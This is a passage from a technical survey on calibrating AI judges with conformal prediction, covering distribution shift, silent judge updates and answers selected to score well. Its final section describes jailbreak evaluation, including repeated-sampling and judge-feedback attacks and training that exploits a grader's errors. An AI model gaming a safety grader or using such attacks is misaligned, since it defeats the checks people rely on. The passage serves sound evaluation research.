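A 90% interval needs labels from at least 9 systems, a 95% interval from at least 19 and a 99% interval from at least 99. Ordinary split conformal prediction has the same minimums, but for answers instead of systems. With only eight systems, even ten thousand labels would give a 90% interval that covers the whole rating scale.

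In the ten-system example, each system gets a weight of 1/11. The nine systems with small errors have a combined weight of about 82%, so reaching 90% also requires most of the tenth system's weight. T is the 90th smallest of that system's 100 errors, or about 3.8 points if they are spread evenly between 2 and 4. The interval now covers about 90% of the tenth system's answers, but it includes almost every score on the 1-to-5 scale. With only ten systems, one of which is very different, the data can't support a narrower interval for an eleventh system.

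A developer could also draw one labeled answer at random from each system and apply ordinary split conformal prediction. This is valid, but it discards most of the labels, and the interval depends heavily on which answers are drawn. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with the hierarchical method in simulations with an 80% coverage target. With ten calibration groups of two observations each, coverage was 85.5% for the hierarchical method and 81.8% for single draws. With fifty groups of five, coverage was 81.3% and 80.5%, respectively, and it varied less between runs with the hierarchical method.

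Hierarchical coverage is still an average over systems, so a 95% guarantee allows one system in twenty to have no coverage. Lee and colleagues describe an older method, Double Conformal, that comes closer to guaranteeing coverage for each system. It finds a high quantile of the errors within each system and then a high quantile of those values across systems. For a 90% target, it uses the 95% level both times, so T is large enough to cover the errors on about 95% of the answers in about 95% of new systems. Lee and colleagues consider the method too conservative because its average coverage is well above the target. For safety benchmarks, where a reader usually cares about one particular system, the wider intervals may be worth it.

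The hierarchical proof also requires the data, including the number of labels per system, to be exchangeable. This requirement fails if raters label more answers from the newest systems. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) drops it, but assumes that the number of labels is independent of how a system's data are distributed. That assumption would fail if raters labeled more answers from systems that seemed dangerous.

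The main obstacle is finding enough systems. C-SafeQA and the human-labeled sample in *AI Security Leaderboard* each cover only four. Without enough, a developer can only hope that calibration on earlier systems holds for a new one, as the agreement threshold did in Jung and colleagues' test on unseen systems.

### Intervals for the ratings of 55 models

Chatbot leaderboards have human judgments for many more systems. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used votes from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, to build intervals for whole models. Their target was each model's Elo rating, a number computed from its wins and losses against other models. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its predicted chance of winning is

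1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Kargi and Salinas collected scores from eight judges, each on about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models. Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both presentation orders, and the average difference decided the winner. They used these results to calculate a judge-based Elo rating for each model, to compare with its rating from human votes.

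The nonconformity score was the absolute difference between the two ratings, divided by a bootstrap estimate of the sampling error in the judge-based rating. Each of five random splits used 27 models for calibration and 28 for testing. For 90% coverage, q is the 26th smallest of the 27 scores, which gives expected coverage of 26/28, or 92.9%. For 95% coverage, q would be the largest score, and a 99% interval would be infinitely wide.

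The judges mostly ranked the models as people did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings were too spread out. On average, they rated the weakest quarter of the models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. For every judge, the judge-based rating minus the human rating rose with the human rating, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.90.

Here the judge overrates stronger models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated them. The likely reason is how wins are counted. If a judge scores one answer 8.1 and another 8.0, the first gets a full win, even though people would be almost evenly split. A better model with a slight edge on most prompts therefore wins far more often with the judge than with people.

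Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win or loss with a probability. If the judge's scores for two answers differ by s points, the first answer counts as winning with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βs)).

Fitting β to human votes on the other models gave values between 0.36 and 0.60 and required no human votes on the model under test. With β = 0.5, a difference of 2 points counts as a 73% chance of winning, and one of 0.1 points as 51%. The average error of the judge-based ratings fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the intervals became much narrower.

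| Judge | Median width, wins and losses | Coverage | Median width, probabilities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 261 | 95.0% | 78 | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 249 | 94.3% | 133 | 94.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 244 | 97.9% | 75 | 92.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 235 | 90.0% | 143 | 96.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 220 | 95.7% | 78 | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 212 | 90.0% | 74 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 187 | 95.7% | 103 | 94.3% |
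| Qwen3-32B | 132 | 88.6% | 78 | 92.1% |

An interval 261 points wide extends about 130 points either way, enough to turn an even match into a 68% chance of winning. An interval 74 points wide extends 37 points either way, which raises the chance only to 55%. The narrower intervals can separate models whose scores are moderately far apart, but not neighbors on a leaderboard.

Kargi and Salinas's own comparison suggests that most of the improvement comes from shrinking an exaggerated scale, although they attribute it to the information in the size of the score differences. When they counted every win as a 75% chance, regardless of the size of the difference, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 points for fitted probabilities in the same test. They chose 75% after seeing the results, which gives the fixed value an advantage. Fitting β is useful in practice because the developer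 doesn't need to know the best value in advance.

Using several judges helped only if their scores were calibrated. Averaging the eight judges' fitted probabilities gave an error of 15.9 points, compared with 18.5 for the average single judge. Averaging their votes gave an error of 43.7 points, because the judges shared an exaggerated scale. Fitted probabilities also don't remove family bias. On the main dataset, all eight judges overrated models from their own family relative to other models, though the effect was small and didn't explain the trend with model strength.

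A safety developer could use the same approach with the gap between the judge's harm rate and the human rate for each earlier system. These gaps would probably also follow a trend. For the judge in the first section, with 80% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity, the gap is +5 points for a system with a true rate of 1% and −5 points for one with a true rate of 40%. Fitting a line to the rates of some systems and calibrating on others would remove this trend and narrow the interval. The remaining variation would come from differences between systems in the judge's error rates. A 95% interval would still require at least 19 systems for calibration, plus those used to fit the line.

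### Newer models and newer data

In a random split, the residuals are exchangeable despite the trend with model strength, contrary to what Kargi and Salinas say, because strong and weak models are equally likely to land in either half. The trend widens the intervals, but coverage stays close to the target, as the table shows. The trend can push coverage off target when the new models are stronger than the calibration models, which is the usual situation for a developer.

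They tested this on a newer set of LMArena votes by calibrating on models that appeared before a cutoff date and testing on later ones. Three cutoffs in May 2025 left 23 to 30 models for calibration and 20 to 27 for testing. With plain wins and losses, 90% intervals covered 77.8% of the later models on average across five judges, and only 66.0% at the worst cutoff. With fitted probabilities, the intervals covered 93.0% on average and 89.6% at the worst cutoff, and they were narrower, at 129 points instead of 208. Removing most of the trend before calibration made errors on older models a better guide to errors on newer ones. The cutoffs spanned only three weeks, so the test doesn't show how long a calibration set stays usable.

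Prediction intervals calibrated on one dataset can be unreliable on another. Kargi and Salinas took β and q from the original LMArena votes and applied them to the newer set. Reusing β raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points, but reusing q reduced the coverage of nominal 90% intervals to 71.2%. Recomputing q from models in the newer data, with β unchanged, raised coverage to 94.0%. On a set of French conversations, coverage was 82.4% with the old q and 94.6% with a new one. A developer who reuses a judge on new prompts would therefore need fresh human ratings for a group of earlier systems on those prompts, even if the judge's scores still track human preferences well.

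## Coverage lost under distribution shift, and methods that try to restore it

Conformal intervals can lose most of their coverage when the calibration and test answers come from different distributions. Some methods are meant to restore coverage without new human labels, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, which a developer can't check without labeling some of the new answers.

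### How much coverage a shift can cost

A shift matters only if it changes the distribution of the nonconformity scores. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Call the distance between the calibration and test scores d. If the answers are independent, coverage falls by at most d:

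1. If the new answer's score came from the calibration distribution, the interval would contain the human rating with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whether the interval contains the rating depends only on the calibration scores and the new score.
3. Giving the new score its true distribution changes the probability of any such event by at most d.
4. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023) prove a more general bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The bound allows each calibration example to differ from the test example in its own way, and it allows weights chosen in advance, so a developer can give last year's labels less influence than this month's.

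Suppose the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval extends 1.645σ in each direction. The table shows what happens if the judge's bias then changes while the spread of its errors stays the same.

| Change in bias | Coverage | Lowest coverage allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5σ | 86% | 84% |
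| σ | 74% | 69% |
| 2σ | 36% | 33% |
| 3σ | 9% | 9% |

If σ is 0.6 points on a five-point scale, the interval extends about 1 point either way. A 0.6-point change in bias then raises the miss rate from one in ten to about one in four.

A developer can't calculate d for a new benchmark without human ratings, because the test answers' nonconformity scores depend on those ratings. Once someone has measured coverage, the bound gives a minimum for d. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on news summaries and tested on dialogue summaries, coverage for consistency was 18% to 24%. If the method was valid on its calibration data, d was at least 0.66.

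Human ratings of a random sample of the new answers give a direct estimate of coverage. If 74 of 100 ratings fall inside their prediction intervals, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 64% to 82%, so coverage is below the 90% target.

### Thresholds carried from one benchmark to another

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures how distribution shift affects selective judging, where the judge decides only the cases it is confident about. The judge compares two answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities it gives to the same answer being better. SCOPE accepts the verdict if this average is far enough from 50%. For a 10% error target, it uses the most permissive threshold at which the number of accepted calibration verdicts is at least 10 × (errors among them + 1), such as ten verdicts with no errors or twenty with one.

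The proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap because it treats the calibration and test examples as interchangeable after the threshold is set, even though only the calibration examples were used to set it. Suppose a judge errs on 12% of comparisons and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. With some calibration sets, SCOPE would still accept verdicts from this judge, and 12% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. In practice, average error was at most 10.0% when the calibration and test examples came from the same benchmark, so the larger errors below are due to the shift.

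Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on one human-preference dataset and applied them to another. RewardBench is the easiest of the three. The table gives the range across four judges.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Errors among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 14.9% to 20.3% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 15.7% to 19.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 9.9% to 12.2% |
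| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 7.9% to 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 3.8% to 6.7% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 3.5% to 5.3% |

The results for Qwen2.5-32B show why the threshold failed. This judge was right on 89% of RewardBench comparisons, so it could decide 98% of them and stay within the target. On MT-Bench it was right on 78%, but the same threshold still accepted 98% of its verdicts because its confidence had not fallen with its accuracy.

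In the other direction, the threshold from MT-Bench was too strict for RewardBench, where the same judge decided 67% of comparisons with an error rate of 3.5%. A threshold that is too strict wastes human labels but doesn't mislead anyone. Safety developers are more likely to face the harmful case, a threshold that is too lenient, because labeled answers to ordinary prompts are easier to collect than labeled answers to jailbreaks.

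Badshah and colleagues conclude that thresholds transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty. This is slightly overstated, since three of the four judges exceeded the target when they moved from Chatbot Arena to MT-Bench. The paper's advice to recalibrate on the target distribution whenever possible is sound, but a recalibrated judge may decide few comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safe and harmful answers, two smaller judges met the 10% target without any distribution shift but decided only 14% and 20% of the comparisons.

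### Reweighting the calibration answers

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of inputs. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives more influence to calibration answers of the kinds that are more common in the test set:

1. Give each calibration answer x a weight w(x), called the density ratio. This is how common such answers are in the test set, divided by how common they are in the calibration set.
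2. Compute the same ratio for the new answer and attach it to an infinite score.
3. Divide every weight by the total.
4. Sort the scores and let q be the smallest one at which the running total of the weights reaches 1 − α.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose people have labeled 800 answers to plain prompts and 200 to rewritten ones, but 80% of the benchmark's prompts are rewritten. The judge's absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point on plain prompts and between 0 and 3 points on rewritten ones. For a 90% target, ordinary calibration gives a q of about 1.5, which covers every plain prompt but only half of the rewritten ones, so coverage on the benchmark is 60%. The density ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for plain prompts and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for rewritten ones. With these weights, q rises to about 2.6 and coverage returns to 90%.

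The weights also make q less precise. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 308, so the 1,000 weighted labels give roughly the same precision as 308 unweighted ones.

The guarantee requires the true density ratios and a calibration set in which every kind of test answer could appear. If the calibration set has no rewritten prompts, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs may change between the calibration and test sets, but the distribution of human ratings for a given input does not. In the example, the share of rewritten prompts may change, but the judge's errors on them must follow the same pattern in both sets.

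### The full text or only the judge's score

To use these weights, a developer has to decide what counts as the input. The assumption is plausible if the input is the full text of the prompt and the answer, because people who follow the same guidelines should rate a text the same way whichever system wrote it, and so should an unchanged judge.

The density ratio is very hard to estimate when almost no text appears in both the calibration and test sets. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell test answers from calibration answers. If it gives an answer a probability p of coming from the test set, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), multiplied by the number of calibration answers and divided by the number of test answers. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, they don't overlap, and weighting the calibration answers can't correct for the shift.

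Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found this problem in an audit of 13 judges on eight kinds of task, such as math problems, summaries and factual questions. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers tested whether a correction learned on one task worked on another. Their classifier, which used the words of the questions, typically separated the two tasks perfectly. After the standard stabilizing steps, the weights were almost equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The average squared error of the corrected probabilities was 0.362 both with and without the weights.

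In an artificial test where the two sets did overlap, estimated weights cut the squared error from 0.324 to 0.256 and the true weights gave 0.257, so the software wasn't at fault. When the researchers instead changed how often answers with a given score were correct, even the true weights made no difference.

The tasks in this audit were very different, so they were easy to separate. Two systems that answer the same prompts would be harder to tell apart, and a classifier given only the prompts could not do it, because the shift would be entirely in the answers.

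If the input is only the judge's score, the ratio is easy to estimate. With ratings from 1 to 5, a developer compares how often the judge gives each rating in the two sets. But the assumption is then much stronger, because a rating of 2 has to mean the same thing for every system. That assumption fails if the judge is lenient toward one model family.

Weighting based on the judge's flags can fail even when the judge's error rates are constant. Take the judge from the first section, with 80% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity. If 9% of a system's answers are harmful, 60% of the flagged answers are harmful. If 1% are harmful, only 13% of the flagged answers are. Weights based on the flags can't correct for this change in the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

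Another family of methods handles label shift. These methods assume that only the share of harmful answers changes between the two sets, while the judge scores harmful answers the same way in both, and harmless answers the same way in both. The weights depend on the label, and developers can estimate them from the judge's scores. In the audit by Afrin and Shihab, a correction of this kind helped when the researchers created a pure label shift. Between real tasks, however, it raised the average squared error and made the probabilities worse in 49% of the transfers.

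A few labels from the new task were more useful than any of these weights. Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, fits one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. It made the probabilities worse in 9% of transfers when fitted to 16 labels from the new task and in 13% when fitted on the old task, so the advantage of the new labels is small and uncertain. The advantage is much larger for a method that fits two numbers, which made the probabilities worse in 12% of transfers when fitted to the new labels and in 34% when fitted on the old task. The paper compares the 9% with the 34%, but these figures come from different methods.

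### A small state between the text and the score

In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI). The method turns each answer into a small set of features, called a state, meant to explain the judge's errors. It then computes the density ratios for the states instead of the texts. They prove that this restores the target coverage if the assumptions of weighted conformal prediction hold for the states. They also report that when the model, the way of generating responses or the topic changed, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other methods.

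A later paper with some of the same authors describes the steps in more detail. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, use RoWCI to produce reward intervals for training a language model:

1. A judge extracts the state from each labeled answer.
2. A small model learns to predict the reference label from the state.
3. The absolute errors of this model on separate calibration answers are the nonconformity scores.
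4. A classifier learns to tell the states from step 2 apart from the states of new answers. Its estimates supply the weights for the calibration answers in step 3.

Training changes the model's answers, so the researchers estimate the weights again at every step. In a toy task where GPT-2 had to pick the best of ten words, the intervals covered 92.6% to 94.4% of the true rewards, against a 90% target. This is weak evidence about safety judges, because the task involved no judge and its states were properties of words, such as how common they are. All the training methods compared also used the same weighted intervals, so the results don't show whether unweighted ones would have done worse.

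The state should include everything that affects how people's ratings differ from the judge's. If the judge is lenient toward systems from its own model family, the state should record the graded system's family. But if the calibration set has no answers from that family, the states don't overlap and the weights can't correct for the shift. Leaving the family out restores the overlap but makes the assumption behind the weights false, because the difference between people's ratings and the judge's still depends on the family.

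### Weights for groups with uncertain shares

A simpler option is to sort answers into a few groups, such as answers to plain and to rewritten prompts, and give each group one weight. The weight is the group's share of the test set divided by its share of the calibration set. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) also allows for sampling error in these shares. It computes a confidence interval for each share and finds the weights compatible with all the intervals. Its prediction set includes every label that any of those weights would include.

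In the earlier example, suppose the developer knows the calibration shares exactly but has checked only 50 test prompts, of which 40 were rewritten. The 95% interval for the share of rewritten prompts is 66% to 90%. Using the worst case, 90%, raises q only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.67 points.

The other terms in the guarantee are harder to control. Coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ.

Here δ, which the developer chooses, is the chance that at least one confidence interval misses the true share. τ is the total variation distance caused by changes within groups, for instance if the rewritten prompts in the test set use different tricks. κ is the average distance between the distributions of labels that people would give to the same input in the two sets. Unlabeled answers can't put an upper limit on τ or κ.

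Shihab and Afrin tested the method with a 90% coverage target on verdicts about whether an answer is correct. Most of the reference labels came from fixed rules. In 336 constructed shifts, only the proportions of the groups changed. Another 336 shifts were between different tasks. "Shortfalls" are the cases where measured coverage was below 90%. The maximum average set size is two labels.

| Shift | Method | Average coverage | Shortfalls | Labels per set |
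|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | No weights | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
| Group proportions | True weights | 96.4% | 27 | 1.70 |
| Group proportions | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
| Different task | No weights | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Different task | Classifier weights | 90.0% | 112 | 1.65 |
| Different task | Estimated group weights | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
| Different task | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

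CS-WCP had the fewest shortfalls in this table, but mostly because it reported both labels more often. When the group proportions changed, unweighted intervals with a 92.5% target had 16 shortfalls and the same average set size as CS-WCP. Between tasks, ordinary group weights with a 92.5% target had 38 shortfalls, fewer than CS-WCP, with slightly larger sets.

The coverage figures also don't show how unreliable the remaining single verdicts are. Almost no sets were empty when only the proportions changed. If the same was true between tasks, an average set size of 1.87 means about 13% of answers got a single verdict. All the misses, 3.8% of answers, must be among them, so roughly 29% of the single verdicts were wrong. Without weights, 39% of answers got a single verdict, and about 30% of those were wrong. CS-WCP raised coverage by giving fewer single verdicts, and those were hardly more accurate.

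Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Shihab and Afrin prove that if the distribution of labels for a given input can change without limit, a method with 90% coverage must report an average of at least 1.8 of the two possible labels. A method that ignores the answer could achieve the same coverage and average by reporting both labels 80% of the time and picking one at random otherwise.

Labels from the test set can show when the assumptions are wrong. The developer compares the share of correct answers within a group in the calibration set with the share in the test set. A clear difference means that more than the proportions of the groups changed. This check found a difference in 71 of the 336 shifts between tasks and in none of the constructed shifts. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because opposite changes within a group can cancel. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal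 Prediction* (2026) also concludes that some failures can't be detected without labels.

### Intervals for the worst case

CS-WCP prepares for the worst case among possible group shares. A developer can do the same for a wider set of shifts by choosing how large a shift the interval must withstand, without estimating the shift itself. The necessary margin depends on how the developer describes the shift:

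- **A limit on total variation distance.** If the test scores are within a distance d of the calibration scores, calibrating for coverage of 1 − α + d guarantees 1 − α. With d = 5% and a 90% target, the developer calibrates for 95%. If d is 10% or more, the interval has to cover the whole scale.
- **A limit on the density ratio.** If no kind of answer is more than r times as common in the test set as in the calibration set, and the judge's errors on each kind follow the same pattern, misses are at most r times as common. Calibrating for a miss rate of α/r is enough. In the example with plain and rewritten prompts, r is 4, so the developer calibrates for 97.5% coverage. This gives a q of about 2.6, the same as the exact weights did.
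- **A limit on the change in bias.** If every error moves by the same amount, and by no more than b points, adding b to each end of the interval preserves coverage.

The interval's width depends heavily on how the possible shifts are described. In the normal example, a change of σ in bias corresponds to a total variation distance of about 21%, so the first approach would require an interval covering the whole rating scale. The third approach needs an interval of ±2.65σ, and a developer who also knows that the errors are normal could use ±2.28σ. Assuming a narrower set of possible shifts shortens the interval but leaves more shifts outside the guarantee.

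Past data can suggest a value for the limit b, such as 0.4 if a judge's bias has differed by up to 0.4 points between earlier graded systems. But these data can't show that the next system will stay within the limit. The limit is particularly doubtful if someone has searched for answers that fool the judge, which the next section covers.

### Adjusting the intervals as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need any assumption about the shift, because it responds to observed misses. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The developer handles answers one at a time and gets a human rating for each after reporting its interval. The miss rate used for calibration, α_t, then changes according to

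α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 4.5 points, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by half a point. Nine successes therefore balance one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Over T answers, α_t moves by γ times the difference between the expected and the actual number of misses. It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it is below 0, the method reports the whole scale, which can't miss, and once it is above 1, the method reports nothing, which always misses. The observed miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

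(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting value of α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 19 percentage points after 100 labeled answers and 1.9 points after 1,000. A smaller γ keeps the interval width steadier but weakens the guarantee for a given number of answers. With γ = 0.005, the limit after 1,000 answers is 18 points.

This guarantees only average coverage over the long run. Misses can cluster just after each shift, when a reader most needs the interval. In principle, a method could meet the target by reporting the whole scale for 90% of answers and an empty interval for the rest.

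Adaptive intervals also suit monitoring better than benchmarking. A company that has people rate a random 1% of its system's conversations gets a steady stream of labels that it could use to adjust the intervals for the other 99%. The answers in a benchmark run usually arrive all at once, and if people rated every one, nobody would need the judge's scores. Treating each new system as one step doesn't help, because after ten releases the limit on the difference between actual and target coverage is above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

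### When the judge changes

A judge update changes the nonconformity scores even if the graded system and the prompts stay the same. If the developer knows about the update, this is the easiest shift to repair. The human ratings don't depend on the judge, so the developer can run the new judge on the stored calibration answers, compute new nonconformity scores and set a new q without collecting new human labels. The developer must have kept the full prompts and answers along with the ratings, and must refit any quantile models that use the judge's output.

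Rerunning the judge restores the guarantee only for answers like the stored ones. If the graded system has also changed, the new q reflects the new judge's errors on answers from old systems. The developer should choose between new judges using a separate set of labeled answers, as with judge prompts.

A silent update is more dangerous, because nothing in the benchmark results shows that q is out of date. Developers who use a judge through a company's interface may know only the model's name. Afrin and Shihab could identify their hosted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only by a dated model name, so they published its raw responses. Their main judges were open models that they ran themselves, and they got exactly the same scores when they scored the answers again.

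tianpan.co's *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (2026) recommends a fixed set of anchor answers that the developer has the judge score again regularly. The anchors should span the whole range of scores and include cases close to a cutoff, and they should stay private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. If an update changes 5% of a judge's verdicts, 59 randomly chosen anchors have a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict. The developer also needs to know how much the scores vary between runs of the same judge, or ordinary randomness will look like an update.

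Anchors chosen because they are close to a cutoff can detect a change, but they aren't a random sample of the benchmark, so the developer has to rerun the stored calibration set to get a new q. Until then, comparing old and new scores on a large random sample of unlabeled answers gives a temporary margin. If the score moved by more than m points on a share s of the answers, widening the old interval by m points at each end keeps coverage at most s below its previous level. With m = 0.5 and s = 2%, for example, a 90% interval still has at least 88% coverage. This works because the new judge's error on an answer can exceed the old judge's by at most the change in the score.

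## Answers selected or optimized to score well with the judge

A 90% prediction interval can miss most of the answers selected for their high judge scores. A high score can mean that an answer is very harmful or that the judge overrated it, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. The coverage guarantee then fails even if all the answers were exchangeable with the calibration set before selection.

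Attackers and testers who keep the answers with the highest harm scores make a system look less safe than it is. Training a system to score well with a safety grader has the opposite effect, because it favors answers that the grader wrongly scores as safe.

### Why the highest score carries a large error

Suppose a system gives ten answers to a prompt, and people would rate all ten equally harmful. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, a 90% prediction interval extends 1.645σ on either side of each score. The highest-scoring answer has the largest upward error, which averages 1.54σ. Its interval contains the human rating only if all ten errors are below 1.645σ, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 100 answers, the probability falls to 0.6%.

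The conformal proof assumes that the new answer's nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank, but selection makes high ranks more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as a case of selective inference, where a guarantee that holds on average can fail for examples chosen by looking at the data.

The effect is weaker if the ten answers differ in true harm, because the top score then partly reflects a real difference. If true harm varies as much as the judge's errors do, the average error of the top-scoring answer falls from 1.54σ to 1.09σ. But a judge may be worse at comparing answers to one prompt than its overall accuracy suggests. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among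 answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest judge score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on 120 programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them without seeing the correct solution. The judge's pass rate for a single program was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. For the program the judge picked as the best of the 16, the gap was 59 points, though the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

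Scoring the selected answer again removes part of the inflation caused by selection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise changes from one scoring to the next, so the second score doesn't include the noise that helped the answer get selected. Bias, such as a tendency to rate long answers higher, affects both scores.

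### When any flagged answer counts as a success

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a tester collects 100 independent, harmless answers to each prompt. The chance of at least one false alarm per prompt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A benchmark that counts an attack as successful if any answer is flagged would report an attack success rate of about 63% for a system that never gave a harmful answer. Every flagged answer would be an error, even though the judge is right about 99% of all the answers.

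The 63% figure assumes that the judge's errors on different answers are independent. If the judge instead flagged every answer to 1% of the prompts and no others, the reported rate would be 1%. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If an attack makes 10,000 independent attempts per prompt, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 195,000 to keep the chance of a false success below 5%.

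More attempts also produce more answers that really are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that if a prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. They examined a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% with 392 attempts per prompt and another had 31% with one attempt, so the two rates measured different things. They also sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any attack and counted a prompt as a success if the judge flagged any of 50 answers. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts and system with one answer each, though it used a different judge.

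Using one model to select answers and another to judge them may not help much. When Chouldechova and colleagues used separate models instead of one for both tasks, the reported success rate was only modestly lower. This may be because most of the successes were real, but the two models were also trained in the same way on similar data, so they could have shared many errors.

### Human labels for flagged answers

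*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), which also appeared at ICML, tested judges on answers obtained through attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five attack methods. One samples repeatedly, up to 10,000 times per request, and another uses a judge's feedback. The paper classes the other three as independent of judge feedback, although it describes one of them, PAIR, as using a judge.

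A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every answer, and people labeled only answers it flagged as harmful. They rated each one from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more, meaning at least partial compliance with the request, counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and obtained 4,272 labels through a labeling company. They reviewed 90 of the company's labels and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

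These two batches total 6,642 labels, although the paper gives 6,442 in one place. The paper also swaps two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Its description of the ratings, with 1 the most common and 5 the least common, agrees with the counts. About 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were therefore false alarms.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce this many false alarms. If a request gets 10,000 answers, three of them harmful, a judge that catches all three and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others produces about ten false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, is then 23%.

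The researchers next compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They chose 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of system and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied by combination. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's answers to unmodified requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's.

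Changing the judges' cutoffs would not have helped much. AUROC, a common measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on Llama's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks. It was lowest for the attack that uses judge feedback, as one would expect if the attack had found answers that fool judges. But this is one judge and one system, and there was no consistent rise in judge scores or in human-rated harm in the paper's results as attacks progressed.

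Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because they made many of the same mistakes. One judge assessed 59% of the balanced set correctly but only 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong.

#### How the ranking of attacks changed

In the ranking reversal mentioned in the first section, the attack based on repeated sampling fell from first to last. The correction multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. For instance, a reported rate of 90% with a precision of 20% becomes 18%, while 60% with a precision of 50% becomes 30%.

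This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful answers that the judge missed. It can also correct too much when a request has several flagged answers, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, ten flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. But flags on similar answers often have the same cause, so ten of them may be only slightly better evidence than one.

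#### What the filter hides

Since people labeled only flagged answers, the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. It also can't show how accurate the other four judges are on ordinary answers, because the filter kept the harmless answers that were hardest to judge.

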